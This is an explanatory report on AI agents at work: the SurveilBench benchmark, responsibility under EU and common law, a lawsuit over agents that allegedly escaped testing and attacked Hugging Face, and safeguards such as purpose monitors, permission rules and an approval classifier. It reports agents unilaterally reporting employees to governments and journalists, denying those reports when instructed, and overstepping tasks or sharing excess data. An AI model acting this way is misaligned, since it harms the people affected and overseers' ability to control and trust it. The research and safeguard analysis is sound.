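SurveilBench, the benchmark they then built, has 330 fictional scenarios set in companies, education and police forces. In each one, the agent has to summarise a folder of eleven files. Five contain evidence of something reportable, five are routine and one is a list of contacts, including managers, regulators and journalists. About a third of the scenarios involve serious public harm, such as a dangerous product. Others involve internal problems, such as an employee pasting a company password into an AI tool. The rest involve private matters, such as job hunting, religion or political activity. In 27 scenarios, there is nothing to report.

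Ten models ran each scenario three times with tools to send email and write files. In the baseline runs, the standing instructions told the agent to work according to its values but did not tell it to report anything. Six of the ten models still sent reports in some of the 303 scenarios that contained something reportable. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in a small share, GLM 5.1 in over 35% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in over 90%.

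The paper's abstract gives a much lower range, saying that several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, report users in "at least 3–30%" of cases. The two figures seem to count different things. The figure of over 90% includes any report, and many of Gemini's reports were about misconduct by an institution rather than the user. Even in the scenarios about private matters, Gemini sometimes reported the employer for monitoring its staff. The table shows how often each model sent each kind of report in those scenarios. The columns overlap because one run could produce several reports.

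| Model | About the employee, to government | About the employee, internally | About the employer, to government | About the employer, internally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.4% | 35.8% | 36.1% | 13.9% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.9% | 19.1% | 0.9% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Private matters account for 108 of the 303 scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore made reports about employees in those scenarios in 22% to 36% of all its runs, depending on how much the columns overlap. The same calculation gives about 3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The abstract's range probably counts only these reports, as a share of all scenarios. If so, it is a low estimate, because many of the internal problems also concerned one person's conduct, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reported every one of those to a government body.

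The researchers next wrote a prompt that told the agent to conduct surveillance. They had Claude Opus 4.6 revise it repeatedly, testing each version on an agent that ran Claude Sonnet 4.6. This cost less than $12. With the final prompt, nine of the ten models sent reports in 75–97% of the scenarios, although the researchers had tuned it for only one of them. The tenth, GPT-5.4 mini, sent reports in under 20%. The agents also chose recipients more carefully, sending most reports about private matters to someone inside the organisation. Gemini 3.1 Pro sent far fewer reports to outsiders than it had without the prompt.

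A prompt can also make an agent hide its reports. Four of the models admitted every report when a user asked them directly. After the researchers added an instruction to deny reporting, the models admitted fewer than 10% of their reports.

With the surveillance prompt, most of the models sent no reports in the 27 scenarios that contained nothing reportable, and the others sent reports in fewer than 10% of them. This is a good result, but 27 scenarios are too few to show that false alarms would be rare. If we count the three runs of each scenario as one test, a model with a 10% false alarm rate would have about a 6% chance of passing all 27. The researchers had also used these scenarios to tune the prompt. Over 90% of the benchmark's scenarios contained something to report, whereas only 10 of the 200 drivers in the constructed example were job hunting.

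The unprompted rates are also hard to apply to real offices because a model wrote the documents, all the agents ran in one simple harness, and telling an agent to follow its values may encourage it to intervene. The result for the surveillance prompt depends less on these details. An employer who wants surveillance can get it for a few dollars without training the model.

### Whether agents should report serious wrongdoing

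One SurveilBench scenario describes HarborCell Energy, a fictional company whose home batteries catch fire and injure people. An internal memo concludes that the company must report the hazard, and a manager asks an AI assistant for wording that avoids "fire", "hazard" and "recall". If an agent only summarises these files, the batteries may burn more people. A human employee would have a strong moral reason to contact the regulator. It seems odd to want an agent to care less about the victims because it was only asked for a summary.

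However, an employee can usually find out more before making an accusation, while an agent may have only the folder, which could be a training exercise, an old draft or documents that someone planted to get a rival into trouble. One model may also work for thousands of companies at once. If one folder in 1,000 contains evidence of serious wrongdoing, and an agent reports 90% of those folders and 1% of the innocent ones, it would make 90 justified reports and 999 false ones out of 100,000 folders. Regulators would soon learn to ignore the agent's reports, and the falsely reported organisations would still have had their documents sent to an outsider.

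The test results give little reason to trust current models with this decision. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported every case of serious public harm, but it also contacted journalists about employees in 24% of the runs involving only private matters. It sent some emails to addresses that were not on the contact list. In the same scenarios, it often reported both the employers' surveillance and the employees' behaviour. Jeong and colleagues conclude that some models can recognise surveillance as harmful without applying that judgement to their own reports.

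A company also can't easily predict what a model will do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 contacted a government body in 6% of SurveilBench's serious cases, but in 52% and 80% of runs on two smaller whistleblowing benchmarks. It contacted nobody when the researchers gave it real emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed after an accounting fraud. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported often in all of these tests. Jeong and colleagues describe the models' behaviour as consistent across the tests, which is true of Gemini but hardly of Sonnet.

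Automated reporting can be acceptable when people have agreed on its limits beforehand. Banks, for example, use monitoring systems to find suspicious transactions and alert regulators. People, rather than the software, decide in advance what kind of conduct counts as wrongdoing and whom to tell. An agent could work within similar limits if tests on mostly innocent records showed that it rarely raised false alarms.

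Without such an arrangement, an agent should not contact outsiders on its own initiative, but it can still refuse to help conceal the danger. The HarborCell agent could decline to remove the word "fire", tell the user why and put the memo's conclusion at the top of its summary, where every reader will see it. This will sometimes fail, because the user may be the manager who is hiding the fires, and in many of the serious scenarios the organisation's internal channels have already handled the matter badly. Leaving the decision to people means that some harm an agent could have exposed will continue. With today's models, this is probably less harmful than sending large numbers of false or intrusive reports.

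Under contextual integrity, as Jeong and colleagues also note, a report about a serious crime may be an appropriate flow of information even though the monitoring that made it possible was not. At the delivery firm, a supervisor might be shortening drivers' recorded hours to hide illegally long shifts. An agent could discover this by comparing months of van positions with the timesheets, but it could also find the visits to the clinic in the same data. An agent that saw only averages for each address would discover neither. The firm could instead give each driver a copy of their own recorded hours, so that drivers could check them and decide whether to report any falsification.

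## Who is responsible, in ethics and in law

The manager who learned about driver 83's clinic visits had only asked why some rounds ran late. The supplier had sold the firm a route-planning agent, and the company that trained the model had never heard of driver 83. All three can truthfully say they did not intend the manager to learn about the visits.

### Blame without knowledge or control

People normally blame someone for a harm only if that person knew, or should have known, what was likely to happen and could have prevented it. Delegating work to an agent makes both conditions harder to meet. A dispatcher who gives an agent a goal does not know which steps it will take, and may learn about them only after the parcels have moved.

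The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to deserve the blame for what it does. When a conventional machine causes harm, we can blame the operator for misusing it or the manufacturer for building it badly. But a learning machine acts on rules that its manufacturer did not write and cannot fully predict, and its operator may be unable to correct it in time. Matthias concluded that society must either give up these machines or accept a gap in responsibility. He was writing about machines that keep learning during use. An LLM agent's parameters usually stay fixed, but its memory files keep changing, which makes its behaviour hard to predict in much the same way.

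In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that blame tends to fall on the nearest person, who absorbs it as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash, and so shields the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot switched off and abruptly left the pilots to fly by hand. A dispatcher who approves the sixtieth request of the afternoon could end up in a similar position. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites a legal scholar's warning that the human overseer could become a "liability sponge" for failures they cannot realistically prevent.

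One reply to Matthias is that somebody chose to deploy an unpredictable system and can be blamed for that choice. Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) discusses a doctor who harms a baby with a treatment that a recent medical journal had shown to be dangerous. The doctor was unaware of the danger only because they had not read the journal, so we can trace the blame back to that earlier failure. Similarly, a firm that gives an agent broad access without testing it has contributed to its own ignorance of the risks.

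Manuel Vargas's *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) points out that blame can be traced back to an earlier choice only if the person could have foreseen, at that time, roughly what would follow. Much then depends on how precise that foresight must be. What the delivery firm could have foreseen seems specific enough for blame. It could not have predicted a note about counselling on Tuesdays, but it could have predicted that an agent with access to every van's movements, and a goal that made drivers' habits useful, would learn about those habits.

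Two firms might deploy the same agent with the same careless permissions, and through bad luck only one of them might harm anybody. If blame depends on the choice to deploy, both firms deserve the same amount. But a firm can owe something for a harm without deserving much blame for it. Bernard Williams's essay *Moral Luck* describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of their own, but still has a connection to the death that a bystander does not. A firm that profits from an agent can likewise owe an explanation and compensation to the people the agent harms. Even when nobody deserves severe blame, it is often fairly clear who should pay compensation.

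### People who never chose the agent

The delivery firm chose to accept the agent's risks, but its drivers and customers did not, and neither did the stranger who lost a place on the gym waitlist. Reed and colleagues put a "recipient" at the far end of the AI supply chain, someone who experiences what the AI does but had no part in producing it. With a chatbot, the affected person is usually the user. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent can also affect people who receive its emails or own accounts it changes, and they may not know that AI was involved.

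It would be impossible to get consent from everyone an activity might harm. Every van on the road puts pedestrians at some risk, for example, and nobody asks them first. A more workable standard is whether the people affected could reasonably accept the risk, whether they benefit from the activity and whether they can object. A customer who gets an unnecessary text from the delivery agent loses little and can reply. The stranger at the gym gained nothing, was not asked and could not object beforehand. The user's instruction did not make up for the lack of permission, because the place on the list did not belong to the user.

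Drivers may know about the agent, but they depend on the firm for their wages, so a signed consent form is weak evidence that they really agree. For the same reason, European data protection authorities accept employees' consent as a legal basis only in exceptional cases.

### Who knows what in the supply chain

Regulation usually assumes that an organisation can predict and control the risks of its own activity. Reed and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for agents because knowledge and control are spread across different companies. The developer of the model knows its limitations but not how each customer will use it. The company that adapts the model for a particular industry often has less technical expertise. The firm that uses the adapted model understands its own business best but may not know about faults that others found earlier.

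A firm may not know about a risk because a supplier kept it confidential or never noticed it, or because the risk arises only when somebody combines several products. In the delivery firm's case, the model's developer might know that the model readily infers health problems from places people visit, and the supplier might know that the traffic tool's map labels clinics. Neither knows that this customer stores every van's position for 30 days.

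Reed and colleagues want the user to remain primarily responsible, but they also want regulators to consider how much each supplier contributed to a risk, knew about it and could have prevented it. Contracts could in theory require suppliers to share what they know, but suppliers protect confidential information, and customers can hardly ask for warnings about risks they don't know exist.

They also point out that a firm that monitors its agent closely produces evidence a regulator can use against it, while a firm that monitors very little can plead ignorance. If the law punished only what firms actually knew, the delivery firm would be safest if nobody opened the agent's memory file. Holding firms responsible for what they should have known removes much of this advantage, though a regulator still has to discover the problem.

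### Intended purpose and drift under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has no separate category for agents. It regulates AI systems according to their use, and divides most duties between the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. A system's intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If that purpose is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, the provider must manage the risks, test and document the system, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight.

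The list covers hiring, promotion and dismissal, as well as systems that allocate tasks based on workers' individual behaviour or traits, or that monitor and evaluate their performance. A system that assigns parcels by address and van capacity is therefore not high-risk on this ground. But if it gives driver 83 a lighter round on Tuesdays because of what it has learned about the driver, the list covers it.

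An unplanned function fits badly into this scheme because nobody wrote it into the documentation. The Act partly addresses this by giving a deployer the provider's duties if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. Nannini and colleagues advise companies that sell general-purpose agents either to exclude uses such as employment, by contract and by technical means, or to build for the strictest rules that a foreseeable use would trigger. The technical means matter because a contract clause would not have stopped the delivery agent from saving its note.

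A provider must also reassess a high-risk system after a substantial modification. This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan for in the original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent's choice among documented tools, or its use of information in its context, is not a substantial modification if the provider tested and documented this behaviour. If an agent updates its model's parameters based on what happens in use, that may well be a substantial modification, unless the provider planned for it.

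Nannini and colleagues consider "emergent behavioral drift" the hardest case. An agent might combine its tools in a new way, or build up a memory that gradually changes what it does, without anyone altering the product. The delivery agent's notes on its drivers are an example. To tell drift from ordinary variation, the provider would need to take regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and policies, and compare its behaviour with what the original assessment covered. They conclude that companies cannot lawfully sell high-risk agents in the EU if they cannot trace such drift.

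That conclusion follows fairly well from the Act's rules on logging, accuracy and oversight, but it is premature because the paper, which appeared in April 2026, treats those rules as already binding. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since 27 July had postponed the high-risk duties. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt until their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether a growing memory file could count as a change in design.

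The definition of substantial modification also depends on an original assessment. A route planner sold as an ordinary business tool never had one, so there is nothing to compare its later behaviour with. The more useful test then is whether the deployer changed the tool's purpose. The agent's drift probably does not count as an act of the firm, but a manager's monthly request for a list of employees likely to leave clearly does.

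Once the duties apply, a deployer will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversight, check the input data it controls, monitor the system and suspend it if risks emerge. Reed and colleagues note that most of these are duties to take care, not guarantees that no harm will occur. An employer will also have to tell workers before it uses a high-risk system on them.

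Some of the Act's bans already apply, including those on inferring workers' emotions and on using biometric data to deduce a person's religion. They would not help the driver who parks near a mosque every Friday, because both concern biometric data, such as faces and voices, and not a van's location.

### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covers most of what went wrong at the delivery firm. It places the main duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Reed and colleagues argue that a firm makes such a decision when it chooses an agent that can work out its own methods, so it cannot disclaim responsibility for what the agent does. They cite the Dutch tax authority, whose scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from minority groups as suspected fraudsters. The Dutch data protection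 regulator rejected the authority's defence that no person had decided to discriminate.

The purpose limitation rule forbids using data for a purpose incompatible with the one for which it was collected. To judge compatibility, a controller considers how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the likely consequences for the people concerned and any safeguards. Using van positions to estimate how long each address takes would probably be compatible, since both purposes concern deliveries. Predicting which drivers will resign probably would not, because drivers would not expect it, the consequences could be serious, and the firm has no safeguards. A controller must also tell people before it uses their data for a new purpose, which is difficult if an agent has found the purpose by itself.

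Data about health and religion gets stronger protection. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that this protection covers data that reveals such facts only indirectly. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the prohibition on processing such data applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. Both points matter for agents, because the delivery firm could not defend itself by saying that it never wanted health data, or that driver 83 was only visiting a partner who works at the clinic.

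A controller must carry out an impact assessment before processing that is likely to put people at high risk. In it, the controller describes the processing, evaluates whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks to people and the measures against them. Systematic tracking of 200 employees with a new technology would almost certainly require an assessment. The controller must also review the assessment when the risk changes, which could happen when a new model version can infer more from the same records.

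The GDPR also restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and affect people legally or in a similarly significant way. A lighter round on Tuesdays might not have a significant enough effect, unless it reduces the driver's pay. The restriction could cover a list of drivers likely to leave, even if the manager makes the final choice about shifts. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision where a lender relied heavily on it. A manager who routinely denies the better rounds to everyone on the agent's list relies on the list much as that lender relied on the score.

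Reed and colleagues describe the GDPR's obligations as absolute on paper but closer to "due diligence" in practice, partly because regulators tend to go easier on organisations that followed their guidance. Another reason is that the Court of Justice held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) that a regulator can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent breach, though the regulator need not show that management knew about it. A firm that breaks the rules through an agent's wholly unexpected act can therefore escape a fine if it had taken proper care. Whether the firm should have foreseen the agent's behaviour matters again when the regulator decides whether to fine it.

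### Platform workers and defective products

The EU Platform Work Directive is more specific about the inferences the delivery agent made. It bars digital labour platforms from using automated systems to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state, to collect data while workers are not working or offering to work, or to infer their health, religion or trade union membership. Platforms also may not use personal data to predict whether workers will exercise fundamental rights, such as joining a union. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account.

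These rules cover self-employed couriers as well as employees. They would apply to a company like Foodinho, but probably not to a traditional parcel firm that employs its own drivers on fixed routes. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a government misses that deadline, couriers may be unable to rely on the directive in court against a private company.

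The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, even if they were not careless, and it explicitly covers software. To decide whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning or acquire new features. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. An agent's supplier would therefore find it difficult to defend itself by arguing that nobody planned the harmful function.

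The directive, however, compensates only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover a breach of privacy or lost earnings without such damage, so driver 83 would probably get nothing from the agent's manufacturer under these rules. The GDPR does allow claims for distress against the organisations that processed the data. The new directive applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so the 1985 directive still applies to an agent sold before then.

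### Agency and negligence

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, an agent in the legal sense can commit the person it represents to a contract. Software is not a legal person and cannot hold authority or owe damages, but courts can treat what it does as the act of whoever uses it. The United Nations' model law on automated contracting, which Reed and colleagues cite, holds the user to a transaction unless the other party knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. If the delivery agent books an outside courier at the normal price, the firm has to pay. The firm may not have to pay if the agent books 400 couriers for one parcel, because the courier company should probably have realised that this was unintended.

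Employers also have to pay for many of the wrongs that employees commit at work. Reed and colleagues doubt that AI agents are comparable to employees, because agents are less predictable and because responsibility for agents and machines depends on what was foreseeable and which precautions somebody took. The second reason describes negligence well, but an employer can be liable for an employee's wrong even after taking every precaution. The larger obstacle is that the employer is liable only if the employee committed a wrong, and software cannot legally commit one. Unless courts or legislatures extend the rule, a claimant has to show that a person or company was at fault.

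The usual test is negligence, which requires the claimant to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused harm of a foreseeable kind. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who argues that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless people can understand how the system works.

But courts do not require anyone to foresee exactly how harm will happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in. It exploded and burned him severely. The House of Lords accepted that nobody could have expected an explosion, but held that the foreseeable risk of burns from a lamp was enough for liability. By the same reasoning, a claimant would not need to show that the delivery firm could have predicted the agent's sequence of tool calls.

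Some American judges compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. A defendant is negligent if

$$B < P\times L,$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss. Take the risk that the delivery agent lowers parcel weights to get an overweight load accepted. If making the weights read-only costs $500 a year, and the risk it removes is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a crash costing $2 million, the expected loss is $2,000 and the firm should have paid for the precaution. The figures are invented, and $P$ is the hard one to estimate for a new kind of agent. It becomes easier once other firms have reported the same behaviour.

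Negligence law would give driver 83 little help, because it generally does not compensate for distress or lost earnings without physical injury or property damage.

### A chatbot's advice and an agent's acts

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known chatbot case, Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It replied that passengers could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow this. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that the airline had been negligent in giving wrong information and awarded about C$650 in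 damages. The decision does not bind other courts.

Moffatt read the chatbot's answer, believed it and bought a ticket, so the tribunal could apply old rules about misleading statements. Florida's suit over ChatGPT, filed in June 2026, also concerns a chatbot, but its grounds are much broader and include negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). When an agent acts directly on somebody else's system, the victim has usually not read or believed any statement from it.

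California's suit against OpenAI concerns the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* treats OpenAI, rather than its agents, as the wrongdoer. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and it calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

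California is suing OpenAI under two laws. The state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law protects rights that a community shares. The attorney general argues that OpenAI's conduct could put critical infrastructure and the public at risk (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Neither claim requires the state to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face.

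Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) puts the penalty at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the defendants would owe $400,000 together, a trivial amount for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement to each customer as a separate violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and seeks court orders that would change how the company works, which would probably matter more.

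OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The first point may make the suit look unfair, but it also tends to support the claim that the attack was foreseeable. In early December 2026 the case was less than three weeks old and the allegations were still untested.

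*Amazon v. Perplexity* raises the question of who is acting when an agent uses a website. Perplexity, an AI search company, offers an agent that shops on Amazon for its users. A lower court ordered Perplexity to stop, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order on 4 August 2026. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*, the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the court regarded the user, not Perplexity, as accessing the site. *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the judges also thought a ban would reduce consumers' choice and hold back a new technology.

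Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law and that it accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon also began to block Muse, Meta's AI assistant, telling customers that using an unauthorised agent breaches the conditions of use they agreed to.

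The appeals court decided only whether Amazon was likely to win under hacking law, so its reasoning may not extend to other kinds of liability. If courts did extend it, responsibility would move towards users. That seems fair when a shopper asks for batteries and the agent buys them, but less fair when an agent exploits a flaw that the user has never heard of, as happened at the gym. The user would then be answerable for an act that the developer was better placed to predict, which is close to what Elish feared. Amazon's reliance on its conditions of use would also tend to move responsibility towards users, since customers agreed to those conditions.

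### Who is responsible for the driver profiles

Suppose the delivery firm is in the EU, employs its drivers and gave the agent access to their locations without an impact assessment. The table shows how the rules apply to each step.

| Step | Main breach | What the firm could foresee |
|---|---|---|
| The firm gives the agent 30 days of positions and tells it to cut late deliveries | No impact assessment, and more data than the task needs | Before launch, that each van's position is also its driver's position |
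| The agent saves a note about driver 83's Tuesdays | A new use of the data that nobody told the driver about, in a note that may outlast the data | That an agent with a memory would save whatever helped |
| The agent identifies the clinic | Processing health data without a legal ground | That a map with labelled places would reveal sensitive visits |
| The agent tells the manager | Passing on health data that the manager did not need | That the agent would answer questions from its notes |
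| The manager asks every month who may leave | Profiling for an incompatible purpose, and possibly automated decisions | Nothing is left to foresee, because the firm now knows |

The firm, as controller, is responsible for all five. It could argue that it had collected van positions for years without learning anything about counselling, and that it relied on a supplier who described the product as a route planner. That argument became much weaker once the firm bought software that could analyse the positions by itself, and the ICO has publicly warned of unintended inferences. The general function was therefore foreseeable before the agent was deployed, although the particular notes were not.

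The supplier's share of responsibility depends on the product and how it was marketed. If the supplier advertised the agent to delivery firms, connected it to vehicle tracking and gave customers no way to inspect or limit its memory, it was at least as able as the firm to foresee that the agent would profile drivers. Under current law, though, the supplier is harder to hold responsible than the firm. The firm may have a claim against it under their contract, and if the supplier runs the agent on its own servers, the GDPR requires it to secure the data and process it only on the firm's instructions. The Act's high-risk duties do not start until December 2027, and even then the supplier can point to the purpose stated in its documentation. The model's developer is further removed, and its main duty under the Act is to inform companies that build on the model about the model's abilities and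 limits.

The manager deserves little blame for the first message because it asked an ordinary question about late rounds. After reading the answer, the manager could have reported the problem, had the notes deleted and kept the information out of decisions about shifts. A manager who instead asks who else might leave is deliberately seeking this kind of information. From December 2027, that request could also make the firm the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act, with duties to test, document and monitor a product it bought to plan routes.

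## Limiting what agents can do and noticing new functions

The delivery firm could have kept driver 83's clinic visits from the manager by giving the agent less data, or by having someone check its notes. Neither measure would have stopped the agent from cancelling the florist's collection. Each safeguard prevents only some failures, so a firm usually needs several.

### A written purpose

A more useful purpose than "cut late deliveries" would be to assign parcels to vans and put the stops in order, using addresses, parcel weights, van capacity and traffic. The firm could also explicitly exclude some uses, such as ranking drivers or predicting which of them will leave. A written purpose doesn't block anything on its own, but it mainly helps with gradual drift because a reviewer can compare the agent's behaviour with it.

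Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, turned such a document into software. Their monitor, C-Trace, holds a list of permitted purposes and the data that each one needs. It checks every tool call and allows it only if

$$\text{data in the call}\subseteq\bigcup_{\pi}\text{needed}(\pi),$$

where $\pi$ runs over the purposes that the call serves. For example, a shop's agent may look up a refund with an email address and an order number. If it adds the customer's date of birth, the monitor removes that item or blocks the call. When the monitor labelled all data correctly, none of the researchers' attempts to provoke a violation succeeded. With labelling errors at a rate of 10%, up to 12% succeeded, and the false positive rate reached as much as 16%.

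A check like this works on categories of data, so it can miss inferences. The delivery agent needs location data, including a van's position, but the monitor would not detect that one location reveals that a driver attends counselling. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a stricter scheme, which makes a tool available only when the current request justifies the tool's effect. This does not control how the agent later uses the data it retrieves, and the note about driver 83 caused harm weeks after the agent wrote it.

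### Narrow access to data and tools

Removing access is the most dependable safeguard, because it works even when the model's judgement is poor. It also addresses a common fault in tools, which often return far more than a task requires. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to email the payment date from a transaction record to an auditor. The file tool returns the whole record, and the agent sends the auditor the card number too. They define the over-exposed data as

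$$D_{\text{over}}=D_{\text{sent}}\setminus(D_{\text{intended}}\cup D_{\text{needed}}).$$

They tested five existing agents, including Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw, on tasks where the agent read data with one tool and sent something to an outsider with another. The agents sent too much in 759 of 2,337 tests (32%). In those cases, about 80% of the items sent were neither requested nor necessary. The researchers wrote the tasks specifically to test this movement of data between tools, and a panel of language models judged what was necessary, so the 32% does not measure how often agents send too much in everyday work. A tool that returned only the payment date would have prevented the oversharing in the example.

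Narrow access cannot prevent misuse of the access that remains. An agent that can move parcels can move them to the wrong town.

### Rules that users write in advance

The usual safeguard for actions that are necessary but hard to reverse is to ask a person first. People tire of these requests, so it seems sensible to let them set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a test of this idea with 113 American adults who did not work in software.

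Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions, which involved email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of these. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that a model referred to them, including all seven cases of overreach. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

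| | Approved every action | Decided what a model referred | Wrote rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, the people who wrote rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the second group and saved time compared with the first, but neither difference was reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

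Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left those decisions until the agent prompted them. When prompted, they approved most of the overreach. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a person's approval and 15 ran under an "allow" rule. "Never" rules stopped 31 overreach actions, along with 11 actions that the tasks required. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreach actions and nothing useful, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that too.

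The approval rate was higher partly because anyone who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts for it. The experiment does not show why the group blocked less overall. The missing prompts cannot explain it, because the total includes automatic blocks.

"Overreach" here means acting outside the assigned task, which the person may still want. All 31 rule-writers who saw a request to phone the airport approved it, as did most people in the other groups, perhaps because they thought the call was a good idea. An action that a person knowingly approves also falls within the agent's authorisation scope. The study is therefore stronger evidence that "ask" rules rarely set a firm limit than that people approve harmful actions. It also involved no real money or messages.

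The delivery firm could use "never" for actions it can rule out in advance, such as cancelling a collection, and keep "ask" for the few decisions that depend on that day's circumstances. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

### Approval by a second model

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier that reviews Claude Code's actions in place of the user became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. In October the company said it would extend the default to most of its other apps on those plans.

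Fixed rules allow harmless actions such as reading a file. The classifier checks the rest. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval.

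Anthropic compared the classifier with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester got one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. They caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 89.6%. The testers knew they were in a study and had no projects of their own at risk, so they were probably less careful than an engineer would be with a live database.

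The classifier does worse when agents overstep while trying to help. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real cases, it missed 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, it could treat a request to tidy up some code as permission to overwrite the code's history. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, or about one in an afternoon of 200 tool calls. More recently, after the evaluator Apollo Research helped strengthen the classifier, its miss rate on a set of artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

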